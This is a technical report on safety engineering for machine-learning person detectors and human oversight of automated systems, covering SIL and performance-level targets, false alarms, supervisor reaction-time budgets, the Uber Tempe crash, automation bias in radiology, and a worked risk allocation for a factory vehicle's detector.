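Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, applies the machine-learning lifecycle from the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800 to industrial person detection. In its white paper, the institute describes the lifecycle's tasks with examples from its own detector, but it still sees technical and legal obstacles to using AI in safety-critical settings.

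The certification company TÜV SÜD is working with the software company QuantPi on statistical test evidence. QuantPi's platform describes an AI system's behaviour with defined confidence limits, without access to the system's internal parameters or training data. This addresses whether the remaining error probability meets a target. The confidence limits depend on the test sample, so they cannot correct for a sample of 10,000 images taken from only a few encounters.

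Another approach is to use a sensor standard. BSI describes one for safety-related sensors that protect people, which relates their performance classes to SILs. It also covers how dependably a sensor detects people and how the environment affects it, so working electronics alone are not enough. iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists a new draft, prEN IEC 62998-1.

In the EU, the need for an outside examination may depend on whether a fixed network counts as "self-evolving" under the Machinery Regulation. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses an unofficial working definition, which covers software that uses machine learning and works from generalisations derived from data. A fixed person detector would fall under that definition.

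### False alarms

The miss rate alone is not an adequate requirement, because a detector that always stopped the machine would never miss anyone. Adler and Klaes point out that a shutdown can itself be dangerous in some situations. If a forklift brakes hard with a raised load, for example, the load may fall or another vehicle may hit the forklift. Engineers therefore have to analyse needless stops as a separate hazard.

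Reducing false alarms often increases misses. The table below varies the number of detections the aircraft system needs to confirm a sign. It keeps the 10% miss rate per image and adds an illustrative 5% chance that the network reports a sign in an image without one. Both columns again assume independent images.

| Detections required in 12 images | Missed signs per million | False alarms per million groups of 12 images |
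|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 184 |
| 6 | 50 | 11 |
| 7 | 541 | 0.5 |

Requiring seven detections would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the system would miss more than the limit of 200 signs per million. Requiring five would result in far fewer misses, but at 3,000 groups of images an hour, the system would raise a false alarm about every two hours, compared with every 30 hours if it required six. Pai leaves false detections to future work and acknowledges that omitting them makes his requirements too optimistic.

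False alarms can also lead workers to cover the camera or bypass the stop circuit, because needless stops keep costing them time. If a detector misses 0.1% of people but someone has disabled it for 5% of demands, the protection fails on about 5.1% of demands. A function that seemed close to SIL 3 then performs at SIL 1. A designer who anticipates this may accept a slightly higher miss rate to get far fewer needless stops, as long as the function still meets its target.

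*Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from the German accident insurers' DGUV Test, includes tests for both missed people and false alarms. These systems warn the operator of a construction or farm machine. Testers place a person in at least 20 positions in full view and at least ten partly hidden ones, with and without high-visibility clothing in each, and the system must detect the person every time. They also place a cylinder, roughly as wide as a person and up to a metre tall, in at least ten positions, with and without a high-visibility vest, and the system must never report it as a person.

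These rules require at least 60 successful detections. These would support a miss probability below about 5% if they were independent and representative demands, but they are neither, because the machine stands still on flat ground and the tests exclude heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke. The procedure is better at finding obvious gaps, such as a failure to recognise kneeling people, than at estimating a failure rate.

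DGUV Test also does not allow the operator to turn off the audible warning while person detection is active. If detection stops working or someone switches it off, the operator must be able to see that. These measures make it harder to ignore the system, but they do not make frequent false alarms less annoying.

### Certified person detectors

At least one company claims a SIL for a learned detector that stops machines. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces that the Czech company's camera sensor, NeuraSafe, is certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. Invanta calls it the first camera sensor of its kind with such a certificate. The sensor can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or warn the operator when someone enters a dangerous zone. The company has installed its sensors around presses, crushers and robot lines where fences, laser systems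 or radar were not sufficient.

The regional development site Brno Region describes the device as a camera, a computer with a neural network and an electronic module that communicates with the machine. Its main advantage is distinguishing people from material, so a production line can keep running when a forklift collects goods and stop when the driver gets out. In this case, avoiding false alarms is a reason to use a neural network.

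Invanta does not name the certification body or the measures behind the claim. A buyer would want to know how many independent encounters the tests included, what the lighting was, what people were wearing, and how the sensor responds to a dirty lens. They would also want to know whether the certificate covers the network's ability to recognise people or mainly the electronics and the surrounding software.

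SIL 1 is the lowest of the four levels. A crusher that could kill someone who walks in may well need a higher SIL, and the risk assessment for that machine has to determine which one. The Czech trade magazine Technický týdeník, which describes NeuraSafe as a virtual replacement for fences, therefore goes too far when it concludes from its SIL 1 certificate that the workplaces NeuraSafe guards are truly safe. Invanta says it is working on higher levels.

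Other learned detectors have less demanding roles. The camera maker LUIS (2025) reports that its EDGE AI camera passed the accident insurers' tests in March 2025, which certifies it as an assistance system but does not give it a SIL. NVIDIA reports that Agility is building NVIDIA's safety platform into the human-detection system of its humanoid robot, Digit. That system is still in development.

Robotics 24/7's *Sonair unveils world’s first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for human-robot collaboration* describes an ultrasonic sensor that detects people. The sensor has SIL 2 certification and a dangerous failure rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that rate by testing alone would take about 20 million hours without a failure, so the figure has to rest on calculations about the sensor's components. Engineers can make the same kind of calculation for a camera sensor's electronics,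 but they could not use it to work out how often the neural network overlooks a person.

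## Choosing measures when a person decides or supervises

When engineers cannot show that a learned detector is reliable enough by itself, one remedy is to have a person make the decisions or supervise the system. In an advisory design, the system makes a recommendation and nothing happens until the person acts. In a supervised design, the system acts and the person has to step in when it goes wrong.

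People often say that systems that advise a person and systems that a person supervises both have a "human in the loop", but inattention has different effects in each. If a doctor ignores a program's drug recommendation, the patient does not get the drug, whereas if a safety driver ignores a car heading for a pedestrian, the car hits the pedestrian. A supervisor mainly needs enough time to intervene and enough attention to do so. Someone who receives advice may have plenty of time but no longer judge the case independently.

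### The supervisor's time budget

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. The machine then needs time to respond. The supervisor can prevent the accident only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(machine) ≤ t(hazard)

where t(hazard) is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. If the factory vehicle approaches a person 6 m away at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs the last metre to stop, which leaves 2.5 seconds for all four human steps.

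Most measurements of take-over time come from car research. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to brake, steer or press a button after a request or a critical event. The average across 520 experimental results was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Each result is itself an average across drivers, so the standard deviation understates how much individual drivers differ.

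Average takeover times in the experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took longer because they had the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how quickly drivers can take over from how quickly they choose to.

Their statistical model estimates the effect of each condition separately. The baseline is an urgent situation with an audible request, in which the driver is looking at a mounted screen and does not have to consider other traffic.

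| Change from the baseline | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Driver has to watch the road throughout (Level 2) | 1.62 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Driver has to consider other traffic | 2.58 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

Averages are a poor basis for a safety claim because the slowest drivers have the accidents. They also leave out drivers who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot establish a safe time budget.

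Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, list an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these followed a log-normal distribution, which has such a tail, the time needed would depend on how often the driver may be late:

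| Share of takeovers that may come too late | Time the driver needs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.7 s |
| 1 in 100 | 10.3 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.0 s |

If a designer allowed only the average of 4.33 seconds, about 42% of these drivers would be too slow. The last row corresponds to Smith's assumption, in the fault-tree check for MIL-STD-882E, that an operator fails once in 1,000 demands. It is also the least certain row, because it extrapolates far beyond the data a small experiment can provide.

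Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer, because a driver who has touched the brake still has to complete the manoeuvre. Across ten experiments, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the recommended budgets left a further 6.00 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers nearly 290 m in the combined 8.65 seconds, so its sensors would have to recognise the problem at that distance.

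The recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and some may still be too short. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tried, so they could not tell whether more time would have helped. If the budget is very long, however, drivers may treat the early request as a false alarm.

Data from real roads show that danger can increase after a person takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off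 than in the five seconds before.

When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. This is a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking active during the handover. It does not show that the drivers did worse than the assistance would have, since brakes take time to slow a car whoever applies them.

### The crash in Tempe

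On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

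| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian enters an attentive driver's normal field of view |
| 1.2 s | The system determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
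| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |

The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It concludes that she would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time within that range, so she might still have responded too late. However, Uber required operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which should make them faster than many drivers in the experiments.

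The system's response left no realistic time for a handover. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, so with 1.2 seconds left, it relied entirely on the operator.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Improving a system can therefore make its supervisor less effective. Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

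The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. Someone who looks away that much, in glances longer than the time budget, will miss roughly a third of the hazards that arise at random, however quickly they react to the rest. Even SIL 1 does not allow that many failures. One trip is too little evidence to generalize about operators, but it shows that attention can matter more than reaction time.

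About five months earlier, Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, who had to both watch the road and make notes on a tablet. It had disabled Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to avoid radar interference. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

### Measures for a supervisor

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, expanded training, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and notify a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB considers the second operator and the attention monitoring a first step toward addressing the problem, but reports no measurements of their effect.

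Uber also kept Volvo's automatic braking active during tests, a change supported by better evidence. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The braking also works when the operator is not watching the road.

Attention monitoring is useful against long distractions, but an alert after several seconds may come too late when the person has only two seconds to respond to a hazard. A camera also cannot fully establish that someone whose eyes are on the road is thinking about it.

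In the few experiments that compared alarm signals, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Signals that also indicated the direction of the hazard did not shorten the average response time further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers put more effort into preparing drivers than into inventing new alarms.

An alarm also works only if the system detects that it needs help. If a detector misses a crouching worker, it sends no takeover request, and the supervisor has to notice the worker without an alert. A remote supervisor whose screen shows only the detector's results has almost no chance of noticing the worker. The supervisor needs a direct view, unprocessed camera images or a separate sensor.

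Practice helps at least briefly, since drivers were about one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. Some of that gain probably came from expecting another request, because drivers who could anticipate a request were about half a second faster than those who could not. A supervisor who has seen no failure for six months lacks this advantage, which is an argument for regular exercises with unannounced failures.

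Workload limits also have some experimental support. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time in direct comparisons, so a ban on phones and tablets is a reasonable minimum. Uber's four-hour limit may reduce fatigue, but the takeover studies do not establish four hours as the right limit.

An analyst can count a supervisor as a safeguard if there is evidence that:

- the time budget covers slow responses and the machine's own delay
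- the supervisor can notice the hazard even if the system does not report it
- working conditions make sustained attention realistic, and someone checks it
- the supervisor has a control that works when the system has failed
- realistic tests support the failure probability claimed for the supervisor

If any of these is missing, it is safer to grade the system as if it had no supervisor. The designer can then add a safe state that needs no human action, such as an automatic stop when the supervisor does not respond. For the factory vehicle, with 2.5 seconds available, an automatic stop is a better choice from the start.

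### How people respond to wrong advice

A doctor reading a scan usually has more time than a safety driver. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists use that time to catch a machine's mistakes. In the design described by the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious the images look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

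| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave an incorrect rating in 54.5% of the cases with wrong advice. As a safeguard against the system's errors, they would reduce the number of errors by less than a factor of two, whereas a SIL 1 function has to reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten. The comparison is rough because an incorrect rating does not always harm the patient.

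The experiment compares wrong advice with correct advice, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without advice. Some of the difference may come from correct suggestions helping them. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, a high rate for a product a hospital would keep using.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

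Experience therefore protected readers much better here than in the mammography study. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, the result is too uncertain to support a rule that experts are safe from bad advice. The tasks also differ, because a reader can inspect a marked blood vessel directly, while a suggested rating summarises the whole image.

### When advice improves decisions

Advice can also make people much more accurate. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level without AI. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

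Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong. If people are right in a share R of cases with correct advice, W with wrong advice and U with none, advice improves their average accuracy as long as the share of wrong advice stays below

(R − U) / (R − W)

If the inexperienced mammography readers would have rated 70% of images correctly without advice, the system would help them if fewer than about 16% of its suggestions were wrong. The 70% is illustrative, but the other two figures in the calculation come from the experiment.

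The calculation assumes that W stays the same as the system improves. If people become complacent with advice as they do with automated control, they check a better system less often, and W falls. An average can also hide where the errors occur. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow incorrect suggestions on hard cases, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

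People can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. A designer who only tries to make people more sceptical of advice could therefore lose much of its benefit.

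### Measures for a person who receives advice

In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test these measures.

The evidence suggests that warnings and explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even when the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A general warning gives people little help in judging a particular case. A probability for each case might help more, but only if the system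 reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, which neural networks often fail to do.

Another measure is to have the person judge first and see the advice afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed some ratings because the AI showed them something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, greater trust in the AI was the main reason.

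Asking people to judge a case before they see the system's answer leaves a record of what they thought independently, but it does not prevent them from deferring to the system. A hospital could use that record to send disagreements to a second reader. This takes extra time on every case, so it makes most sense where a wrong decision could do serious harm. It is unsuitable for a warning that someone has to obey within seconds.

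Training may work better when it covers the specific tool and how people use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent studies suggest language models help physicians more when the physicians are also trained in AI or work with the model in a collaborative procedure. Training in the underlying task matters too, since someone who cannot read a mammogram has no grounds to reject a suggested rating.

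Designers can also make checking easier. People defer to a system more often when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A program that shows the suspicious part of a scan beside its rating, or the raw sensor readings beside a forecast, lets people check the output against the data. Showing part of a scan may still draw their attention away from the rest, so the operator should test the display with deliberately wrong advice.

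In such a test, the operator has to compare responses to similar cases with and without the AI's advice to find out how much the advice contributed to mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts a response as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, which includes responses from residents who would have made the same mistake alone.

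### Is an advisory role a low-risk role?

Several grading schemes rank advice below automatic action. EASA puts assistance at Level 1, and the medical software framework places software that informs a decision in a lower category than software that makes a diagnosis. A good argument for this order is that advice cannot move a machine or inject a drug, so an accident happens only if the system is wrong and the person accepts its mistake.

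But the second event is not independent of the first. In the mammography experiment, wrong advice made a wrong decision much more likely. The lower grade is therefore justified only if the person has:

- time to check the advice before acting on it
- information about the case that does not come from the same system
- the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to disagree

The program that suggests a cruising altitude meets these conditions fairly well, because the pilot can wait, consult other instruments and ask air traffic control. A program that distinguishes a blocked blood vessel from bleeding in a stroke patient meets them if a radiologist reads the scan before treatment begins. At night, a junior doctor may have the same scan but neither the time nor the experience to challenge the result, so the same software's advice effectively decides the treatment.

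The conditions can also fail for only part of the advice. On the hydrogen-fuelled ships, operators can compare the forecast with current sensor readings, but they cannot check its prediction for places without sensors. That role is tolerable because of the independent shutdown rather than the operators' judgement.

Missing advice is harder to catch than wrong advice. If a triage program leaves an urgent scan at the bottom of the queue, the radiologist cannot notice the mistake until they open the scan. The hospital can therefore set a maximum waiting time for every scan, whatever priority the program gives it.

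## A worked allocation for one detector in three roles

All the factory vehicles carry the same learned person detector, so one calculation can show how much the detector's role matters. Suppose a person enters a vehicle's path 50 times a year, the detector misses the person in 1% of these cases, and the vehicle is heavy enough to kill. These figures and all the others about people, detectors and scanners in the calculations are illustrative, but the requirements from standards are real.

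### What the vehicle standard requires

Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. ISO's catalogue entry, *Industrial trucks* (2023), lists the 2023 edition as current but due for revision.

TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains the main requirements of the previous edition, under which person detection and brake control must both reach performance level d (PL d). The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels from a to e. PL d corresponds to a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same band as SIL 2.

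The truck must stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. An older European standard, EN 1525, required only that the detection system generate a signal enabling the brakes to stop the truck. Under the newer wording, the manufacturer must assess the whole chain from sensor to brakes, so a certificate for the scanner alone is not enough.

The truck may travel at its rated speed if person detection is active and there is more than 500 mm of clearance ahead and on both sides. When detection is muted, the limit is 0.3 m/s, and floor markings or extra warnings are necessary. ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), the final draft of the current edition, has a mandatory annex on preparing the operating zone.

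TÜV Rheinland points out that the standard does not cover people who step sideways into the truck's path. At 2 m/s, a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² needs a metre to stop, so no sensor can prevent a collision with someone who steps out half a metre ahead. If one entry in 1,000 happened that late, these entries would cause 0.05 collisions a year whatever the detector's role. The calculation therefore covers only entries that leave room to stop. Blind corners need a different measure, such as a fence or a lower speed limit.

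The next edition may also exclude learned detectors. Its draft dates from June 2026 and was open for comment until 9 September, according to DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026). The scope in BSI's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification* excludes hazards from "self-evolving behaviour or logic (e.g, artificial intelligence)". The final draft of the 2023 edition has no such exclusion.

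If ISO keeps this exclusion, a manufacturer could still use the standard to justify a laser scanner but would need other evidence for the detector. As in the Machinery Regulation, it is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that no longer learns, although the use of AI as an example suggests a broad reading.

### The detector with a scanner behind it

If people always step aside for a vehicle that the detector has slowed, the laser scanner has to act only when the detector misses someone:

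50 × 0.01 = 0.5 demands a year

If the scanner's stop function fails once in 1,000 demands, the expected number of harmful events is

0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 a year

That is one in 2,000 years for a single vehicle, or one in 20 years for a fleet of 100.

A failure probability of one in 1,000 is compatible with PL d. At the weak end of the PL d band, the function's dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. With a test for hidden faults every 2,000 hours, a fault goes undetected for 1,000 hours on average, so the function is unavailable 0.1% of the time. Safety scanners usually test themselves far more often. But this calculation covers only equipment faults, and a scanner with no faults can still miss an arm or a leg outside the plane it scans.

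The assumption that people step aside needs checking too. Someone lifting a box with their back to the vehicle may not move, and then the scanner has to stop the vehicle even though the detector worked. If nobody moved, the scanner would have to handle all 50 demands, and the expected number of harmful events would rise a hundredfold to 0.05 a year, though the vehicle would be moving more slowly. The designer can avoid this by having the detector stop the vehicle when a person stays in its path.

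### The detector alone

Without a scanner, every miss is a harmful event:

50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year

That is one every two years, a thousand times as many as with the scanner. To match the vehicle with a scanner, the detector could miss only one person in 100,000 (0.0005 / 50). By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. At 50 encounters per vehicle a year, a fleet of 100 would need 60 years to collect them.

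This target is harder to meet than the required SIL may suggest. People enter the path more than once a year, so the function's SIL under IEC 61508 depends on its failures per hour. A rate of 0.0005 a year is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which falls in the SIL 3 band. But one miss in 100,000 is the lowest failure probability per demand that can be claimed for a single system under IEC 61508. At its actual miss rate of 1%, the detector would fail about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is too often even for SIL 1.

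PL d would also not be enough to match the vehicle that has a scanner, because a function at the weak end of PL d could fail dangerously about 0.009 times a year, 18 times the target.

### The detector that only keeps a log

A vehicle whose detector only records near misses still needs a scanner to meet the standard. Nothing slows the vehicle beforehand, so the scanner has to act on all 50 entries, and the expected number of harmful events is 0.05 a year whether the detector is on or off.

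Relying on the log can lead managers to remove a protection that is working. Suppose a gate keeps nine out of ten people out of the aisle. After a year, the log shows about 50 entries and no injuries, so the managers decide that the aisle is quiet and remove the gate. Then 500 people a year enter the vehicle's path. The scanner fails for an average of 0.5 of them a year, the same number the detector misses when it is the only protection.

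The log was 99% complete, so a better detector would not have prevented this. The managers used a count from an aisle with a gate to predict what would happen without one. To make that prediction, they would have needed to know how many people the gate turned away.

A failing detector can mislead them too. If dirt on the lens makes it miss 80% of people, the number of log entries drops from about 50 to 10, which looks like an improvement. On a vehicle that uses the detector to slow down, the same dirt would cause about 40 scanner stops a year instead of one every two years, and someone would probably investigate.

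### When one cause disables both protections

The figure of 0.0005 assumes that the scanner is no more likely to fail when the detector has missed someone. Steam, thick dust, a knock to a shared bracket or a fault in a shared power supply could make both fail at once. An error in the vehicle's estimated position could mute the scanner in the wrong place and make the detector search the wrong part of the image.

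Let N be the number of entries a year, m the share the detector misses, s the scanner's ordinary failure probability, and c the share of detector misses with a cause that also disables the scanner. The expected number of harmful events is

h = N × m × [c + (1 − c) × s]

| Share of detector misses that also disable the scanner (illustrative) | Harmful events a year | Average interval for one vehicle |
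|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 0.0055 | about 180 years |
| 5% | 0.0255 | about 40 years |
| 10% | 0.0505 | about 20 years |

If 5% of misses share a cause, the risk is about fifty times higher than if misses were fully independent. Buying a scanner that fails ten times less often would reduce the risk by less than 2%, because nearly all the harmful events come from the shared cause. Moving the scanner to its own bracket and power supply could reduce it much more.

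Measuring such a small share in operation is hardly feasible. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of misses share a cause would require the scanner to respond correctly after each of 2,995 detector misses. At one miss per vehicle every two years, this would take about 6,000 vehicle-years. The trial of the detector alone takes just as long, because 0.1% of the 1% of people the detector misses is again one person in 100,000.

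The scanner therefore changes how engineers can obtain the evidence they still need. They can list possible shared causes of failure and create each one deliberately, for example by filling the aisle with steam or disconnecting the power supply. The vehicle passes if the scanner still works or if losing the scanner stops the vehicle. Engineers cannot make a comparable list of everything that might cause a neural network to overlook a person. Their list of shared causes may also be incomplete, so the vehicle should stop whenever it loses the scanner's signal.

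### How the two schemes grade the roles

The table applies MIL-STD-882E and ISO/IEC TR 5469 to the detector. The column for a light vehicle assumes that the worst credible harm is permanent partial disability. The log has two rows because its grade depends on how managers use it.

| Detector's role | Control category in MIL-STD-882E | Index, heavy vehicle | Index, light vehicle | Usage level in TR 5469 |
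|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the vehicle, with an independent scanner to stop it | Semi-autonomous | SwCI 1 | SwCI 2 | C, on a condition |
| Is the only protection | Autonomous | SwCI 1 | SwCI 1 | A1 |
| Keeps a log that managers use for safety decisions | Influential | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | C |
| Keeps a log that nobody uses for safety decisions | No safety impact | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 | D, if segregated |

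The military matrix gives the heavy vehicle's detector the same index with or without independent protection, as it does for the supply vehicle's steering software. JS-SSA bases the index on the severity of a failure before any mitigation, so the hazard stays in the catastrophic column even with the scanner. A detector with no backup can't get a stricter index because SwCI 1 is the strictest in the matrix.

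TR 5469 separates the two roles because the detector performs the safety function itself only when there is no scanner. But its table lists the same requirements for levels A1 and C, so the different labels alone do not change the work required.

Neither grade reflects the thousandfold difference in danger between the two arrangements, which MIL-STD-882E covers in a separate assessment of risk that includes probability. Over ten years, the expected number of harmful events in a fleet of 100 vehicles could be 0.5 with independent scanners and 500 without scanners. Under the standard's verbal definitions, the first risk would be Serious and the second High. If 5% of misses share a cause with scanner failures, the expected number with scanners could be about 25, and that risk would also be High.

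Under TR 5469, the difference can affect the technology class, which depends on the necessary risk reduction. Showing that a detector misses at most 1% of people takes about 300 encounters without a miss, so an assessor could reasonably accept class II for the vehicle with a scanner. Class III is more realistic for a detector that must miss no more than one person in 100,000.

A note in the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards also limits Level C to AI whose failure is not critical to the acceptable risk, a condition the detector may not meet. With the detector switched off, the scanner faces 50 demands a year, and the calculation gives 0.05 harmful events a year. That figure is pessimistic for a hidden hardware fault, because the first collision would reveal the fault, but even the 0.009 dangerous failures a year that PL d allows are far above 0.0005. If the factory has accepted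 only 0.0005 harmful events a year, it depends on the detector as well as the scanner, and the detector belongs at A1.

The log is hard to grade under MIL-STD-882E. A tutorial published by NDIA repeats the narrow reading of the influential category, which would exclude a log about vehicles that can kill. The redundant fault tolerant category does not fit either, because it requires several independent protections and this vehicle has one scanner. SwCI 3, the matrix's entry for influential software and catastrophic harm, is a sensible minimum.

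Under TR 5469, the log is at level D only while it has no effect on the safety function. A separate computer prevents it from disturbing the scanner electronically, but a manager could still decide to remove the gate because of what the log shows. In the example, removing the gate multiplies the demands on the scanner by ten, which puts the log at level C.

### Measures for each role

For the vehicle with a scanner, most of the money should go into the scanner and the brakes. They need to reach PL d as installed, and the scanner's stop signal should reach the brake control without passing through the detector's computer. The detector may learn only during development, as level C requires. If the factory can make the risk acceptable without the detector, for instance with a gate or a lower speed limit, the detector becomes an extra protection and the condition for level C is met. In a military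 contract, the developer would still have to complete the SwCI 1 tasks for the detector.

For the vehicle without a scanner, the best measure is to fit one, or another sensor that works differently from the camera. If none works in that factory, the standard's speed limit for muted detection is a reasonable starting point. At 0.3 m/s, the vehicle has about one forty-fourth of the kinetic energy it has at 2 m/s, and it stops within a few centimetres once the brakes act. It can still crush someone against a wall, so the 500 mm clearances still matter. A 100 m trip would take about five and a half minutes instead of 50 seconds, so the owner has good reason to look again for a suitable sensor.

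The logging vehicle needs its scanner and a detector that cannot send commands to the vehicle. It also needs an operating rule that nobody may remove a barrier or raise a speed limit based on the log alone. Once a quarter, someone should count entries independently for a day and compare the count with the log. If the managers want to remove the gate, they should first count the people it turns away and repeat the calculation with that number.

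### What an assessor should ask to see

Under JS-SSA, a developer should be able to answer "How did you meet LOR [level of rigour] requirements?" and "Where is the evidence?" The evidence has to cover more than the miss rate. For example, a detector may find a person correctly but let the vehicle speed up again before the person has left the aisle.

For the vehicle with a scanner, an assessor should ask for:

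- a count of entries from a source other than the detector, which cannot count the people it misses
- the expected number of harmful events with the detector switched off
- a diagram that traces the detector and the scanner to their power supplies, position data and brakes
- tests in which the detector was off and the fully loaded vehicle stopped before touching a stationary dummy
- the list of possible shared causes, with a test result for each

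For the vehicle that relies on the detector alone:

- the reasons why no second sensor is practicable
- the number of independent encounters in the tests, and how the testers chose the people, postures and lighting
- the number of needless stops, and any record of workers bypassing the detector
- the edition of ISO 3691-4 the manufacturer used, and the evidence for any hazard that edition excludes

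For the logging vehicle:

- the names of everyone who receives the log, and the decisions they have based on it
- the latest comparison between the log and an independent count
- an inspection of the detector's hardware for connections that could carry commands, including unused ones, since JS-SSA warns that ready-made components often have undocumented functions

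## Repeating the allocation when the role changes

Safeguards suit only the role that engineers analysed. When the factory managers removed the gate, they changed how the log was used but not the detector. Many role changes happen this way, when someone makes a reasonable decision about speed, staffing or data and nobody notices that it also changes what the system can do or who can correct it.

| Change | Illustrative example | Sign that it has happened |
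|---|---|---|
| Someone widens the system's authority | An engineer lets the detector brake harder so that vehicles stop sooner | A limit in the settings has gone up |
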